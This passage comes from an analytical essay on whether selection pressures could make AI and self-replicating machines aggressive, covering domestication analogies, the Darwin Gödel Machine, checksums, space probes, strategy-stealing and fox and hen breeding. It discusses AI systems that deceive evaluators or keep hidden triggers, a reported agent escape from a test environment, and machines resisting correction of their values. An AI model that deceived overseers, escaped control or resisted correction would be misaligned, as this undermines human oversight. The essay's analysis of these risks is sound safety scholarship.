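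Boudry's inclusion of unthinking choices also weakens the earlier argument from foresight, as does research on real domestication. Spengler, Tang and Dal Corso (2025) report that their field has moved away from the idea that people domesticated species quickly and on purpose, and now favours slow, unconscious processes. Lord, Larson and colleagues (2025), in *A universally applicable definition for domestication*, question whether human control is the right test, and say that no existing definition reliably separates domestic populations from others. A farmer with no plan can still get rid of a dog that bites him, but he is less likely to notice a trait that grows slowly or harms only his neighbours.

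A second objection is that selection continues after a company has built its model. The company may select for docility, but platforms that use the model may select for whatever holds people's attention or slips past filters, and criminals may select for skill at attack. This later selection could restore traits that the company had bred out. Boudry agrees that this can happen, but compares it to tobacco companies designing cigarettes to be as addictive as possible, which did great harm but came from the pursuit of profit rather than blind evolution.

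### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The two sides also disagree about the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that Zhang and colleagues described in 2025. It keeps an archive of coding agents, which are programs that carry out software tasks by themselves. It picks one agent as a parent and uses a language model to write a modified version. It tests the new version on programming problems, and the scores largely determine which agents become parents. The process can build on itself because writing a better agent is also a programming task.

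Müller, Steels and Szathmáry cite the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system of coding agents that modify their own code, as a sign that AI research is edging towards the ecosystem scenario. Boudry disagrees because people chose the tests used to select the agents. One test, SWE-bench, measures how well agents fix bugs, and the other, Polyglot, is a set of coding challenges. No agent reproduces outside the system, and all of them are still selected by the standard that their makers set.

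The agents count as domesticated under Boudry and Friederich's test. But the researchers use their judgement mainly in choosing the tests, and software can then run many generations without anyone approving each parent. It is as if a farmer built a gate that admits only heavy cows to the bull, and then left. His herd would get heavier, but it would also get better at anything else that opens the gate. The machine's agents gain nothing by harming each other as long as their scores depend only on their own work. If they shared a computer and could raise their rank by slowing their rivals down, the same tests would reward sabotage.

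The details of the test are therefore a better guide to the danger than the label "breeder". Rana and Singh make a related complaint when they ask for measurable thresholds.

### What a breeder can see

Boudry responds to the warning that tests of behaviour can miss rare catastrophic failures by arguing that until recently breeders also relied on what they could observe. For thousands of years, people successfully domesticated dogs by choosing them for how they looked and acted, with no knowledge of their genes. He grants that this approach carries some risk.

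Mistakes in breeding dogs are easier to contain than mistakes in developing AI, though. When a breeder misses a dangerous trait, one dog bites someone, and people learn from it before the trait has spread far. A developer may release millions of identical copies of a model, all with any dangerous trait that testing missed.

Boudry gives a better answer to the claim that breeding for intelligence will erode control. Programmers have spent decades selecting chess programs for skill, and the programs now far surpass the best human players but are no harder to control than before. Skill can clearly increase without producing an urge to dominate. But a chess program can only choose moves, so its skill gives it no means of resisting anyone. A system that can write software and persuade people does have such means. The chess example shows that the correlation between ability and evasiveness can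 be zero, but not what the correlation is in such a system.

Boudry adds that a drive for dominance would have to come from a programmer or from thousands of generations of blind selection (elsewhere he says millions). That may be true if evolution has to build the drive from nothing. Spreading behavior that already exists can be much faster, as it was for the hawks among the doves. Language models learn from human writing, which is full of threats, lies and fights, so they can already produce such behavior when something prompts it.

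### Deception

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry said that current AI systems are already skilled at deception, and that some keep hidden triggers despite ordinary safety measures. Boudry explains away reports of deceptive AI by arguing that language models continue stories, so a model placed in a scenario about a rogue AI will write what a rogue AI would do, just as it will declare its love in a romance.

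Boudry says deception in biology means sending false signals that benefit the sender's own survival or reproduction. A moth whose wings mimic something else doesn't know what it is doing, but the genes for its markings spread because the markings fool predators. A deployed language model is different, he says, because its propagation doesn't depend on whether it deceives anyone.

This is hard to reconcile with Boudry's earlier essay, where he says that deception seems to harm a system's prospects because AI laboratories retrain the model and select against the behaviour in later releases. If so, propagation does depend on deception, and specifically on whether it succeeds. Laboratories can select only against behaviour they detect, so a model that deceives them well enough to pass will have more descendants than one they catch, even if neither has desires.

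Boudry and Friederich raised a different objection. A system that hides its selfishness to pass selection must already be selfish, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. This objection applies to a scheming machine, but not to a variant that happens to behave well in tests and badly elsewhere, because selection can favour such a variant even if it has no motives. They also say that a Darwinian explanation would need deception to build up over many generations without provoking an effective response, and that nobody has given a compelling reason to expect this. Imperfect inspection favours whatever is hardest to detect, which is a mechanism by which deception could build up, but not evidence that it has.

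Some evidence supports Boudry's view that AI is domesticated. He cites Will Rinehart, who argues that competition has pushed companies towards better alignment (making systems do what people intend) and that newer models score better on alignment tests. However, a model that had only become better at recognising tests could get the same scores, which makes this evidence less convincing.

Müller and colleagues fear that AI systems could gain leverage over people. They think it hardly matters whether deception evolved or came from training, because either kind would give a system that leverage.

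### How close the danger is

In their original paper, Müller and colleagues asked whether the world was approaching "a kind of Wuhan moment". Boudry objected that the virus behind COVID-19 came from a lineage shaped by hundreds of millions of years of selection in wild animals, while AI has always been under human control. The researchers replied that he had misread them. They meant that people had known every conceivable route by which a new disease might jump from animals, and that stricter regulation could have constrained those routes. They cited the recent self-copying experiments as a sign that the danger is close, but accepted that evolution had not produced that ability.

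Boudry doubts that anyone had mapped all those routes. Before 2020, he says, many epidemiologists thought influenza was the most likely cause of the next pandemic. He expects it to be just as hard to predict which feral AIs might cause trouble. He may be right about the history, but it hardly supports waiting. If nobody can tell in advance which self-copying programs will be dangerous, there is more reason to stop people from releasing any of them.

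Boudry supports such a ban but rejects the precautionary principle, which his opponents take from the Rio Declaration of 1992. Under that principle, a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures against a threat of serious or irreversible damage. Boudry replies that precaution also kills people. Denmark and many other countries suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine over fears of blood clots, although COVID-19 caused far more clots than the vaccine did. His objection is strongest against measures that would sacrifice large benefits. Centralised control over all AI reproduction would probably end the publication of model weights, and people would lose whatever good they do with them. A ban on releasing programs that copy themselves without permission would sacrifice much less.

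Some readers of his second essay thought it was already out of date. They pointed to an incident in 2026 in which AI agents from OpenAI broke out of an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One reader described the agents' use of many short-lived computing environments as a form of replication. The incident is good evidence that systems that seem obedient can escape their owners' control, but it is not yet evidence of evolution, which would require some agents to leave more copies than others and to pass on the differences that helped them.

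### If some systems went feral

Boudry and Friederich concede that superintelligent systems could become a grave danger to human societies if they reproduced without human supervision and competed for resources. Boudry even thinks it plausible that some AI will one day go feral, through accident or malice, and that people might never completely eradicate it. After centuries of effort, people have eradicated only one human infectious disease, smallpox.

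He expects a lasting contest rather than a catastrophe. For decades, hackers have written new viruses, some of which rewrite their own code to avoid detection, and defenders have caught up before every computer was infected. Likewise, parasites and predators rarely wipe out the species they feed on. He thinks feral AI could threaten humanity's existence only if one system improved so quickly that nobody had time to respond.

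The record of computer viruses is encouraging, but they are easier to contain than programs that evolve would be. Boudry and Friederich themselves say that most viruses don't vary when they copy themselves, so defenders have mainly faced human programmers rather than evolution. Containment also depends on how quickly defenders act. A program that starts on 1,000 computers and doubles daily reaches 128,000 within a week and about two billion within three weeks, even if it doesn't become any cleverer.

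Comparisons between AI and parasites hold only if the AI depends on people as a parasite depends on its host. A program that lives on people's computers would lose its habitat if it destroyed the economy that maintains them, so selection might favour milder strains. Machines with their own power and factories would have no such reason to spare people. Boudry mentions one exception to his rule about predators, the early humans who hunted several large animals to extinction. He sets it aside because feral AI, unlike those humans, would face capable opponents in domesticated AI.

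Boudry calls those opponents docile. They would be docile towards their owners, but people would breed them to hunt down and fight other programs. In the Hawk–Dove game they would be retaliators, with the advantage that human breeders could maintain their readiness to fight during quiet periods.

Feral machines might also stay fairly gentle for a while. A reader of Boudry's first essay points out that a feral dog is not a wolf. Its ancestors lived with people, and it is still more likely to lick a stranger than to bite him. An AI that escaped after years of breeding for docility could likewise keep much of its good behaviour. How long this lasted would depend on whether the behaviour left the AI with fewer copies of itself.

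### When people choose harm

Boudry replies to many of these worries that a human chose the trait. If a criminal breeds an agent to steal, its thefts aren't evidence that machines naturally evolve towards selfishness, and a law against breeding such agents could help. But this is less reassuring to the people the agent robs, who are in danger whether the cause is the machine's nature or its breeder's intentions.

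Human choice does not guarantee gentle machines, as an example from Domingos shows. In his imagined Robotic Park, an army encloses ten thousand square miles of jungle around a factory. Millions of robots fight for control of the factory, and the winners use it to produce their offspring. Each generation is smarter, faster and deadlier than the last. Boudry and Friederich treat this as truly Darwinian selection, but the army built the park to get the ultimate soldier, and the contest selected for the traits it wanted. The Darwin Gödel Machine is also a contest that people set up and let run, but it rewards fixing bugs, so it does not select for killers.

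Human choices also affect what would happen if the machines escaped human control. A population made up entirely of gentle machines would stay gentle until an aggressive variant appeared. With thousands of breeders, some of whom want machines to use as weapons or for theft, that variant could be bred deliberately. Boudry is reassured by the variety that many breeders produce, but that variety would include aggressive machines, which would escape along with the gentle ones.

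## Designs meant to copy without evolving

Breeders can discard a dangerous variant only after it appears. Some engineers would rather prevent such variants from appearing, or at least from reproducing, so that a population of gentle machines would stay gentle however fast it multiplied.

### Exact copying

Digital instructions make exact copying much easier for machines than for animals. A checksum is a short number calculated from a file, and almost any change to the file changes the number. A new machine can calculate the checksum of its own instructions and compare it with the original. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle (2004) describe using the checksum as an activation key. If the checksum is wrong, construction stops, or the faulty machine marks itself for disposal or destroys itself.

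A 256-bit checksum has about 10^77 possible values, so the chance that it misses a random copying error is about 1 in 10^77. If a trillion machines each made one corrupted copy per second for ten billion years, the chance that the checksum would miss any of them would be less than 1 in 10^47.

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, reports a related proposal from the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation. Designers would encrypt a machine's instructions so that changing a single bit would scramble all the decoded instructions, leaving an altered copy with none it could use. Yudkowsky uses the Price equation to argue that this would leave almost no heritable variation for selection to act on.

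The figure of 10^-77 covers only the arithmetic, though, and the circuit that does it will fail far more often. How much that matters depends on how many faulty copies the circuit has to catch. Ellery and Eiben, in *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?*, plan robots for the Moon that each build two more per generation, which gives over two million machines after 13 generations. They want at most one uncorrected error per 10^15 bits copied. At that rate, if the control software is a billion bits long, one copy in a million will contain an error, so the whole programme will produce about two faulty copies. If the checking circuit misses one faulty copy in a billion, the chance that any robot ever runs altered software is only about two in a billion.

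Checksums protect against accidental changes, but someone who edits the file on purpose can calculate a new checksum for the edited version. Designers can make this harder by signing approved files with a secret key. However, whoever fully controls a machine can remove the signature check, and so can a machine able to rewrite its own software.

### How variation returns

A machine can pass on defects that aren't in its instructions. Freitas and Merkle quote Yudkowsky's comparison with prions, misfolded proteins that cause other proteins to misfold without any change in DNA. A robot arm with a small defect might build arms with the same defect even though the blueprint is intact.

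Yudkowsky doubts that such defects would drive much evolution. He imagines a device that copies itself every 1,000 seconds, and a defect that cuts this to 999.99999 seconds. Defective devices would need about 63,000 years of continuous reproduction to grow from one in a million to half the population. The devices would run out of material long before that. After that, if they rarely wore out, there would be few new ones for selection to act on.

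His argument concerns complex adaptations, which require many changes that build on each other. A commenter on the essay replied that a dangerous change could be simple. If nanobots copy themselves until a separate circuit stops them, a single mutation that disables the circuit would produce a line that never stops copying. Gentleness could be just as easy to lose. The robots on the plain already have arms and can already draw power from a battery, so a robot would only have to lose whatever keeps it from draining its neighbour's. The slowness of evolution therefore gives a gentle design little protection, and the design must rely mostly on exact copying.

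Learning leaves a bigger gap in the check than prions do, because it changes a machine after the machine has passed. Ellery and Eiben would close it by fixing the connections in each robot's neural network before the robot starts work. They would also let robots receive messages but not send them to each other. But they admit that no two circuits built on the Moon will be quite alike, so each network will need some adjustment to suit its hardware.

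Much of what shapes an AI agent's behavior can lie outside the file that its designers check. Two agents may run on identical weights but keep different notes. If one records that rivals abandon a shared server when it floods them with requests, and gives its notes to the agents it launches, they inherit the tactic, and a checksum of the weights will not detect it. Freitas and Merkle consider a replicator less safe if it gathers information from many sources, passes versatile memories to its offspring or exchanges instructions with other kinds of replicator. An agent that reads the web, keeps notes and shares code does all of these. Its designers could erase the notes whenever it copies itself, but each new agent would then have to relearn anything useful in them.

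Fine-tuning and deliberate redesign reintroduce variation. Each new version gets its own checksum, and from then on its copies are exact too. This stops each version from drifting, but it also preserves the differences between versions. If one version is more aggressive and sells better, exact copying will preserve its aggression just as it preserves the gentleness of the others.

### Brittle machines and outside instructions

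In his 1989 paper *Biological and Nanomechanical Systems*, the engineer Eric Drexler gave another reason to think that machines could reproduce without evolving. In a summary quoted in Futurismic's *Intelligent design vs. natural selection*, he argued that anything that evolves must regularly survive small, uncoordinated changes to its structure and remain competitive after each one. Organisms can do this because such changes produced them. A designer can change many parts at once, and the intermediate designs only have to make sense on paper, so an engineered machine doesn't need to tolerate random changes and usually doesn't.

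A comment on the paper, the Foresight Institute's *organic vs machine evolution*, illustrates this with plumbing. To replace a quarter-inch pipe with a half-inch one, an engineer must also change the fittings, valves and supports. If ten parts must change together and each changes by chance in one copy in a million, all ten will change in the same copy about once in 10^60 copies.

According to the same comment, however, mutations happen in the instructions. If the file gives the pipe's diameter once and software works out all the other parts from it, a single error can produce a complete, working half-inch system. Freitas and Merkle therefore prefer a blueprint, which lists the parts and how they fit together, to a recipe for growing the machine step by step. An early change in a recipe can alter the whole body in a coordinated way.

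LaBar and colleagues (2015), in *Does self-replication imply evolvability?*, studied 170 self-copying programs and found that most could evolve but a few could not. The programs came from randomly generated code in Avida, a simulated world for digital organisms. Designers who want a machine that copies itself without evolving would have to look for such a design deliberately and test it.

Neural networks are poor candidates for a design that copies without evolving. Engineers routinely round off a model's weights to save memory, and the model usually works almost as well afterwards. Freitas and Merkle warn that a design produced by an evolutionary algorithm will be easier to evolve further, because the algorithm reached it through a series of small changes that each worked. Ordinary training also moves in small steps from one working network to another. The brittleness Drexler describes may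 keep a molecular factory from evolving, but it probably gives an AI model little protection.

Another approach is to build machines that don't contain their own instructions. In the "broadcast architecture" that *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes, a robot arm receives each command from an outside transmitter as a sound, an electrical pulse or a chemical signal. The machine's offspring inherit no instructions, so they cannot inherit mutated ones, and whoever runs the transmitter can stop all reproduction by switching it off.

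*Nanomedicine, Volume I* compares this arrangement to a living cell, where ribosomes build proteins according to messages copied from the DNA. A virus reproduces by supplying its own messages, which the ribosomes also follow. Similarly, a broadcast machine might obey a stranger's commands, so it would need some way to reject them. If one transmitter controls every machine, anyone who captures it could make them all aggressive at once, without any evolution.

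### Keeping reproduction in one place

In *Robot Evolution*, Eiben and colleagues would allow variation because they want robots to evolve and adapt to mines, damaged nuclear plants or other planets. To control that process, they propose a central reproduction facility with a kill switch, where staff could inspect a new robot's digital plan and destroy it before anyone builds the robot.

They see three risks. Robots could multiply until they use up local space, energy or materials. They could also get better at their assigned task in harmful ways, such as dismantling houses for the stone or cutting up car tyres for the rubber. Finally, they could come to dominate people by being more capable, perhaps with good intentions, as parents restrict what a child may do. Only the robots that take houses apart are clearly aggressive in the sense used here, and they become so because they are selected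 only for how well they do the task.

The robots might also evolve ways around the facility's control. Eiben and colleagues think it very unlikely, but conceivable, that robots would find a way to reproduce elsewhere. They think robots are more likely to stop sharing data about what they do, and suggest a compulsory recorder like an aircraft's black box. They also worry that robots could evolve big eyes or endearing sounds. People who are fond of a robot may give it extra energy, let it reproduce or refuse to use the kill switch. Selection would then favour charming robots, whose spread could harm people even without violence.

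Ellery and Eiben rejected central production as impractical for the Moon because it gives up the exponential growth that makes self-replication attractive. A factory building 1,000 robots a day would take six and a half years to match the output of 13 generations of self-replicating robots. They would instead withhold ingredients the robots need to copy themselves. The robots would depend on Earth for sodium and chlorine, and on a central store on the Moon for tungsten, nickel, cobalt and selenium. Without these ingredients, they could not make magnets, which their motors require.

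Withholding an ingredient such as salt could favour theft, because a robot that takes parts from its neighbours can keep building when the others cannot. In the Hawk–Dove game, this scarcity raises V, the value of winning. Cutting off supplies is therefore safest when the robots copy themselves exactly, because a robot that steals is then unlikely to appear.

Ellery and Eiben also suggest limiting the number of generations, much as many animal cells can divide only a limited number of times. This can help a lot even if some variation gets through. If one robot in a million is aggressive at the start, and aggressive robots make three copies for every two that the others make, they will still be only about 0.02% of the population after 13 generations. The main danger is a mutation that disables the generation counter, so the counter's code needs especially strong protection.

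Ellery and Eiben expect their safeguards to slow evolution rather than stop it. They say partial control is worse than none because it creates an illusion of control. This seems too strong, because a population that stays 99.98% gentle until the programme ends is much safer than one without a limit, even if its designers are overconfident.

### Probes that cross the galaxy

A lunar programme might stop after 13 generations, but self-replicating space probes could keep copying themselves for millions of years, so they would severely test any design meant not to evolve. The physicist Frank Tipler argued in 1980 that an advanced civilisation would send out such probes, that they would have reached the solar system by now, and that their absence suggests we are alone. Carl Sagan and William Newman replied in *The Solipsist Approach to Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (1983) that a prudent civilisation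 would never build them, because probes that kept multiplying could eventually consume the galaxy. A one-tonne probe and its descendants would match the mass of all the Milky Way's stars after about 126 doublings. But every civilisation able to build such probes would have to show this prudence, or somebody would have to enforce it, as with restraint among Ellen and Landry's self-sufficient machines.

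Axel Kowald proposed a different explanation in *Why Is There No von Neumann Probe on Ceres?* (2015). He argued that no copying process is perfect, so errors would build up over generations until the probes could no longer reproduce. Biologists call this kind of collapse an error catastrophe.

The idea comes from the chemist Manfred Eigen, who asked how long a set of instructions can be before copying errors destroy it. Let L be the number of symbols and u the chance of an error in each. A copy is exact with probability Q = (1 − u)^L, which is close to e^(−uL). If the original type makes σ copies for each copy that an altered type makes, it can persist only if

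σQ > 1, or approximately uL < ln σ

If the instructions are a billion bits long and the original reproduces twice as fast as its mutants (σ = 2), the error rate must stay below about 7 in ten billion per bit for the original to persist. At one in a billion, only 37% of copies are exact, and 2 × 0.37 is less than 1, so the original disappears among its mutants. The mutants can survive in Eigen's model, but if the errors also keep probes from reproducing, as Kowald expects, the whole lineage dies out.

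Kowald's argument assumes that probes cannot remove errors fast enough, which is doubtful for digital instructions. Ellery and Eiben note that the resources needed for error correction grow only linearly while the error rate falls exponentially. A probe could throw away bad copies and try again. Even if only 37% of its copies were exact, it would need fewer than three attempts on average to make a good one. Kowald's case is stronger for worn tools and badly calibrated instruments, which can pass on defects that checksums would not detect.

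A lineage with too many copying errors would also die out without becoming aggressive, which is called an error catastrophe. For probes to evolve, errors must be common enough to produce variants but rare enough for the variants to persist. A population that consumed the galaxy would make about 10^38 copies, and at Ellery and Eiben's target of one error per 10^15 bits, about 10^32 of them would be faulty. A 256-bit check that worked perfectly would almost certainly catch them all, but one that failed once in a billion times would let through 10^23. Four such checks would probably be enough, but only if they never failed for the same reason, which would be hard to guarantee for machines built to one design.

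Duncan Forgan considered what might follow in *Predator–Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes* (2019). He assumed that some probes mutate into predators that take their materials from other probes, and he modelled the two populations with the Lotka–Volterra equations, which ecologists use for foxes and rabbits. In their simplest form, with x for prey and y for predators, the equations are

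dx/dt = ax − bxy

dy/dt = ebxy − dy

Here a is the rate at which gentle probes multiply when left alone, b the rate at which each predator destroys them, e the number of new predators built from each destroyed probe, and d the rate at which predators wear out. The populations balance at a/b predators and d/(eb) gentle probes. Suppose that, each century, gentle probes multiply by 10%, each predator destroys 0.1% of them, and 5% of predators wear out, and that two destroyed probes provide enough material for one new predator. The populations then balance at 100 each. If the gentle probes multiply twice as fast, the balance moves to 200 predators and still only 100 gentle probes, because the predators destroy all the extra probes.

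Forgan found that predators and prey could coexist under a wide range of conditions, including when they moved between stars. Many probes would remain, so predation is a poor explanation for why we don't see any. His model doesn't estimate how likely predators are to evolve, but his results suggest that gentle probes could survive them. The predators in the model depend on gentle probes for materials. Predators that could also mine asteroids would depend on them less and might leave none.

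### Machines that guard their own values

A checksum works the same way whatever data it protects, but a capable machine might deliberately protect its own values. Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that most systems with goals would try to keep those goals from changing. He imagined an arsonist trying to alter a book-loving agent so that it enjoys burning books. The agent would resist because a future in which it burns books is terrible by its present standards. By the same reasoning, a gentle machine would refuse changes that made it violent and would check that its copies were gentle too.

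A machine that understood its own notes could stop some of the variation that a checksum misses. For example, it could reject a tactic of flooding its rivals even though its weights had not changed. But it would protect mistaken values just as firmly. If its designers had made it gentle toward people but indifferent to animals, it might resist their attempts to correct this.

Omohundro also described exceptions, including that a machine may gain by changing its goals if others can see the change. For example, it could give itself a desire for revenge, even when revenge would leave it worse off, to deter attacks. A gentle machine surrounded by hawks might therefore choose to become a retaliator. It would then no longer be gentle in the original sense, and it could start a real fight if it mistakenly believed that someone had attacked it.

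Gentle machines that guard their values can also lose ground to aggressive ones from another maker, just as Hendrycks's strict agents lose ground to flexible ones.

### Whether gentle machines can copy ruthless strategies

Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) sets out a condition under which this would not happen. The condition is that for any strategy an unaligned AI (one whose goals conflict with ours) could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans with similar resources could use an analogous one to gain similar influence. The name comes from game theory, where one player can sometimes be shown to do at least as well as the other by copying the other's strategy. Christiano focuses on flexible influence, such as money, computers or land, which is useful for many different goals.

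Suppose people and their gentle machines hold 99% of all resources and a ruthless system holds 1%. The gentle side could divide itself into 99 groups, each as large as the ruthless system and each copying that system's growth strategy. On average, the gentle side would keep its 99%, so selection would favour neither gentle nor ruthless values. The gentle side might do even better by joining forces to shut the ruthless system down.

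Under this assumption, what a machine values is separate from how it competes. A machine that wants people to flourish can spend a century building power stations first, just as a machine that wants only more copies of itself would. Its values need not put it at a disadvantage until it starts using its resources to help people.

Some spending cannot wait, however, because people need to eat. If ruthless machines reinvest everything and grow by 10% a year, while the gentle side grows by only 9% because it supports people, the gentle share falls from 99% to half in about 500 years. Christiano responds by considering only people who care about the long term. If people who reinvest everything own 30% of the gentle side's resources, they keep pace with the ruthless system and still hold about 97% of the total after the others have dwindled, so selection favours patience rather than ruthlessness.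 Wei Dai, a commenter on the post, thought this answer too hasty, because much of the future's value could still be lost if everyone less patient lost their influence.

He also objected that a machine which defers to its owner will inherit the owner's mistakes, which a rival that makes its own plans can exploit. Christiano replied that the owner need not dictate each move and can instead ask the machine to gain flexible influence and keep it under the owner's control. This helps if the owner gives sensible instructions, but Christiano worries that people will hand resources to an unaligned AI because it seems like a good idea at the time.

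The assumption is weakest when the winning strategy is violent. If a ruthless machine can win by destroying its rivals before they can respond, a gentle machine cannot copy the strategy and remain gentle. It must either refuse and lose, or attack and become aggressive, even though its ultimate aims are kind. Under Christiano's argument, machines could therefore keep their gentle values but stop behaving gently.

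Threats create a similar imbalance. A ruthless machine can force one that cares about people to give way by threatening to poison their air, but the same threat wouldn't work on a machine that cares about nobody. The gentle side can respond by making people harder to harm or by stopping anyone who makes such threats, and a gentle design that permits self-defence is in a much better position than one that forbids all force. But protecting people takes resources that the ruthless side can use for growth.

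In a 2025 talk on whether goodness can compete, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks whether good values have built-in disadvantages, even if engineers know how to give AI any values they like. He sets aside whether human workers can keep up with AI. His hardest case is a "locust-like" value system whose only goal is to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. According to a summary of the talk, he considers failures of strategy-stealing a deeper threat than wasteful conflict. He concludes that the best futures would probably require people to restrain such competitors, despite the risks of giving anyone the power to do so.

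### Stopping the competition

Nick Bostrom had reached a similar conclusion in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), arguing that evolution could eliminate everything people care about while still producing complex and intelligent beings. In one of his scenarios, digital minds that can be copied and edited compete for work. Those that keep hobbies, humour or pleasure lose to those that spend all their effort on being productive. Eventually even consciousness might disappear, if minds can work as well without it. This disaster would not require any of the minds to attack another.

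Bostrom's remedy was a "singleton", a world order with one decision-making power at the top. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or a dominant AI. It could change which traits succeed without ending all competition, for example by taxing minds that only pursue growth and subsidising those that lead worthwhile lives. For the robots on the plain, a singleton would serve the same purpose as the penalties in the Hawk–Dove game, and no robot could escape it by moving elsewhere. It would have to act early, though, because minds that pursued only growth might become too powerful to tax.

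In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi extends the problem beyond digital minds. He defines an evolutionary future as one in which competition takes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. His historical example is the rise of farming. Early farmers were worse fed and sicker than hunter-gatherers, but farming fed more people from the same land, so farming societies grew larger and tended to win fights over territory. Most people would probably not have chosen this outcome, and no Stone Age society could have prevented it.

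Assadi identifies three conditions that could prevent an evolutionary future. A world government could ban practices that bring an advantage but that people don't want. States or other powerful groups could coordinate closely enough to do the same without a common government. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that each community could ignore what its competitors were doing. If humanity needs at least one of these, the chance of an evolutionary future is at least the chance that all three fail. For example, someone who thinks there is a 70% chance that there will be no world government, a 60% chance that coordination will then fail too, and a 50% chance that defence won't have the advantage either should put the risk at 21% or more. Assadi doesn't defend any particular figure, but he argues that dismissing the risk requires being very confident that at least one condition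 will hold.

He acknowledges that competition seems fairly weak today. For instance, many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels and have survived the economic cost. But he suspects this freedom depends on unusual wealth and on technology that changes too quickly for selection to settle on the most competitive institutions. If growth eventually reaches its limits, competition may intensify again.

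Advanced AI could also make the future easier to choose. Assadi notes that AI systems need not age or die, that digital error correction could preserve their values for a very long time, and that people could reset systems whose values had drifted. The same tools that would keep a gentle replicator from evolving would then preserve a whole civilisation's decisions, including bad ones. Assadi also warns that trying to prevent unwanted competition could increase other dangers.

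Of his three conditions, a strong defensive advantage requires the least cooperation from others, because a gentle community could stay gentle without its competitors' consent. One reader of Carlsmith's talk put the chance that defence will have the advantage in space at about 80%, and expected locust-like competitors to destroy relatively little in that case. However, defence protects only what a community already holds. Unclaimed planets and asteroids would still go to whoever expanded fastest, so gentle communities could be safe and still end up with a small share of the total.

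## What evolved in animals, digital organisms and robots

Hendrycks expects selection to make AI selfish even if designers try to prevent it, while Boudry and Friederich expect human breeders to keep it tame. They disagree about whether selection tends to produce aggression and how much it helps when a person chooses the parents. Researchers have bred foxes, hens, computer programs and robots under known conditions, some for thousands of generations, and the results provide evidence on both questions.

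### Foxes bred for tameness and for aggression

In 1959 the geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding silver foxes at a research institute in Novosibirsk, Siberia. Most of the founding animals were aggressive or fearful toward people, according to *Human Social Evolution*. *The silver fox domestication experiment* (Dugatkin, 2018) reports that Belyaev's team tested hundreds of foxes in each generation, scored them for tameness, and let only the tamest 10% breed, regardless of their other traits.

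Within six generations, some of the foxes licked the experimenters' hands, wagged their tails at people and whined when people left. These foxes made up 2% of the sixth generation and about 70% of the population decades later, according to Scientific American's *Wild Foxes Can Be Transformed into Pets in a Few Generations*, a first-hand account by one of Belyaev's co-workers.

In 1970 the institute started a second line of foxes, bred for aggression. Johnson, Wittgenstein and colleagues (2015) explain in *Genotyping-By-Sequencing (GBS) Detects Genetic Structure and Confirms Behavioral QTL* that commercial farms usually get rid of very aggressive foxes, and the institute wanted to preserve the behaviour for research. Researchers approached each caged fox, scored how close they could get before it turned hostile and how fiercely it reacted, and used the scores to choose the parents. After more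 than 40 generations of separate breeding, the tame foxes seek out people, while the other line avoids them and is aggressive when someone approaches.

Both lines descend from farm foxes and differ mainly in which animals people allowed to breed. Selection increased aggression toward people only when the breeders wanted it and decreased it when they didn't, as Boudry and Friederich would predict.

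The change was fast but didn't need new mutations. Suppose tameness follows a bell curve and cubs inherit 30% of their parents' lead over the average. The tamest tenth averages about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, so breeding only from them raises the next generation by about half a standard deviation. After six generations, the average fox would be about as tame as the tamest one in a thousand founders.

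The founding foxes also came from farmed stock. *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2019) traces them to fur farms on Prince Edward Island in Canada, where people had bred foxes since the late 1800s and some of the animals were unusually friendly. Belyaev then favoured calm foxes when he picked his first 30 males and 100 females. The Canadian history makes it hard to accept Dugatkin's claim that the experiment began with what amounted to wild foxes. When Belyaev tried the same with wild river otters, so few bred in captivity that he gave up. The speed of the fox experiment therefore depended on variation that already existed, and language models also start with plenty of variation.

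Belyaev's task was easier than an AI developer's in one important way, because tameness did not put a fox at a disadvantage. The farm fed and housed every fox, and snarling at people gained a fox no food or mates. In the markets that worry Hendrycks, a scrupulous agent loses business. The breeders also scored only how foxes behaved toward people, not toward each other.

Lord and colleagues warn that both fox populations are small enough for chance alone to explain large genetic differences between them. Chance could hardly explain why behaviour in both lines moved in the direction people selected, but it better explains some of the foxes' other traits. Dugatkin reports that selection for tameness alone also produced floppy ears, curly tails and mottled coats. If so, the foxes would be an example of correlated traits, and would support the worry that developers who breed for ability will get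 evasiveness as well. But white patches had already appeared on the Canadian farms. Curly tails occur in 9% of the selected foxes and 1% of unselected ones, and Lord and colleagues found no data on whether tamer foxes are more likely to have them.

Hormones are better evidence. Dugatkin says that by the fifteenth generation the tame foxes had about half the stress hormone levels of wild ones, and *Fear and Foxes* reports that tame foxes have less ACTH, a hormone that triggers the release of stress hormones. Even these changes may be part of how the foxes became less fearful, rather than a separate trait that came with tameness.

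### Hens bred for eggs

Belyaev selected directly for temperament, whereas egg companies select mainly for eggs, and at least one unintentionally bred far more dangerous hens.

Hens that share a cage peck each other, sometimes to death, and farmers usually trim their beaks to limit the damage. In 1982 the geneticist William Muir began an experiment to see whether breeding could solve the problem instead. He put all the hens from one father in the same cage, and kept or rejected the whole family according to how the cage performed. *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Muir, 1996) reports that annual mortality fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the sixth, with most of the improvement coming by the third.

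Egg production rose from 91 to 237 eggs a year per hen housed. That figure includes hens that died, so it rises when hens live longer. The average hen survived 348 days of the year instead of 169, and laid eggs on 68% of those days instead of 52%. Longer lives alone would have raised production to about 181 eggs.

Muir kept his unselected hens in single cages, where no other hen could peck them. The fall from 68% therefore doesn't prove that breeding was the cause, since feeding or handling might also have improved over the years. A later comparison, described by Muir, Cheng and Croney (2014) in *Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding*, removes most of this doubt. Researchers put three lines of hens with untrimmed beaks in 12-bird cages under full light. By 58 weeks of age, 20% of the group-selected hens had died, compared with 54% of the unselected hens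 and 89% of the third line, which came from the same commercial stock after a company had bred it for egg production for about 20 more years.

In single cages, the company's hens laid the most eggs of the three lines. In shared cages, the group-selected hens did.

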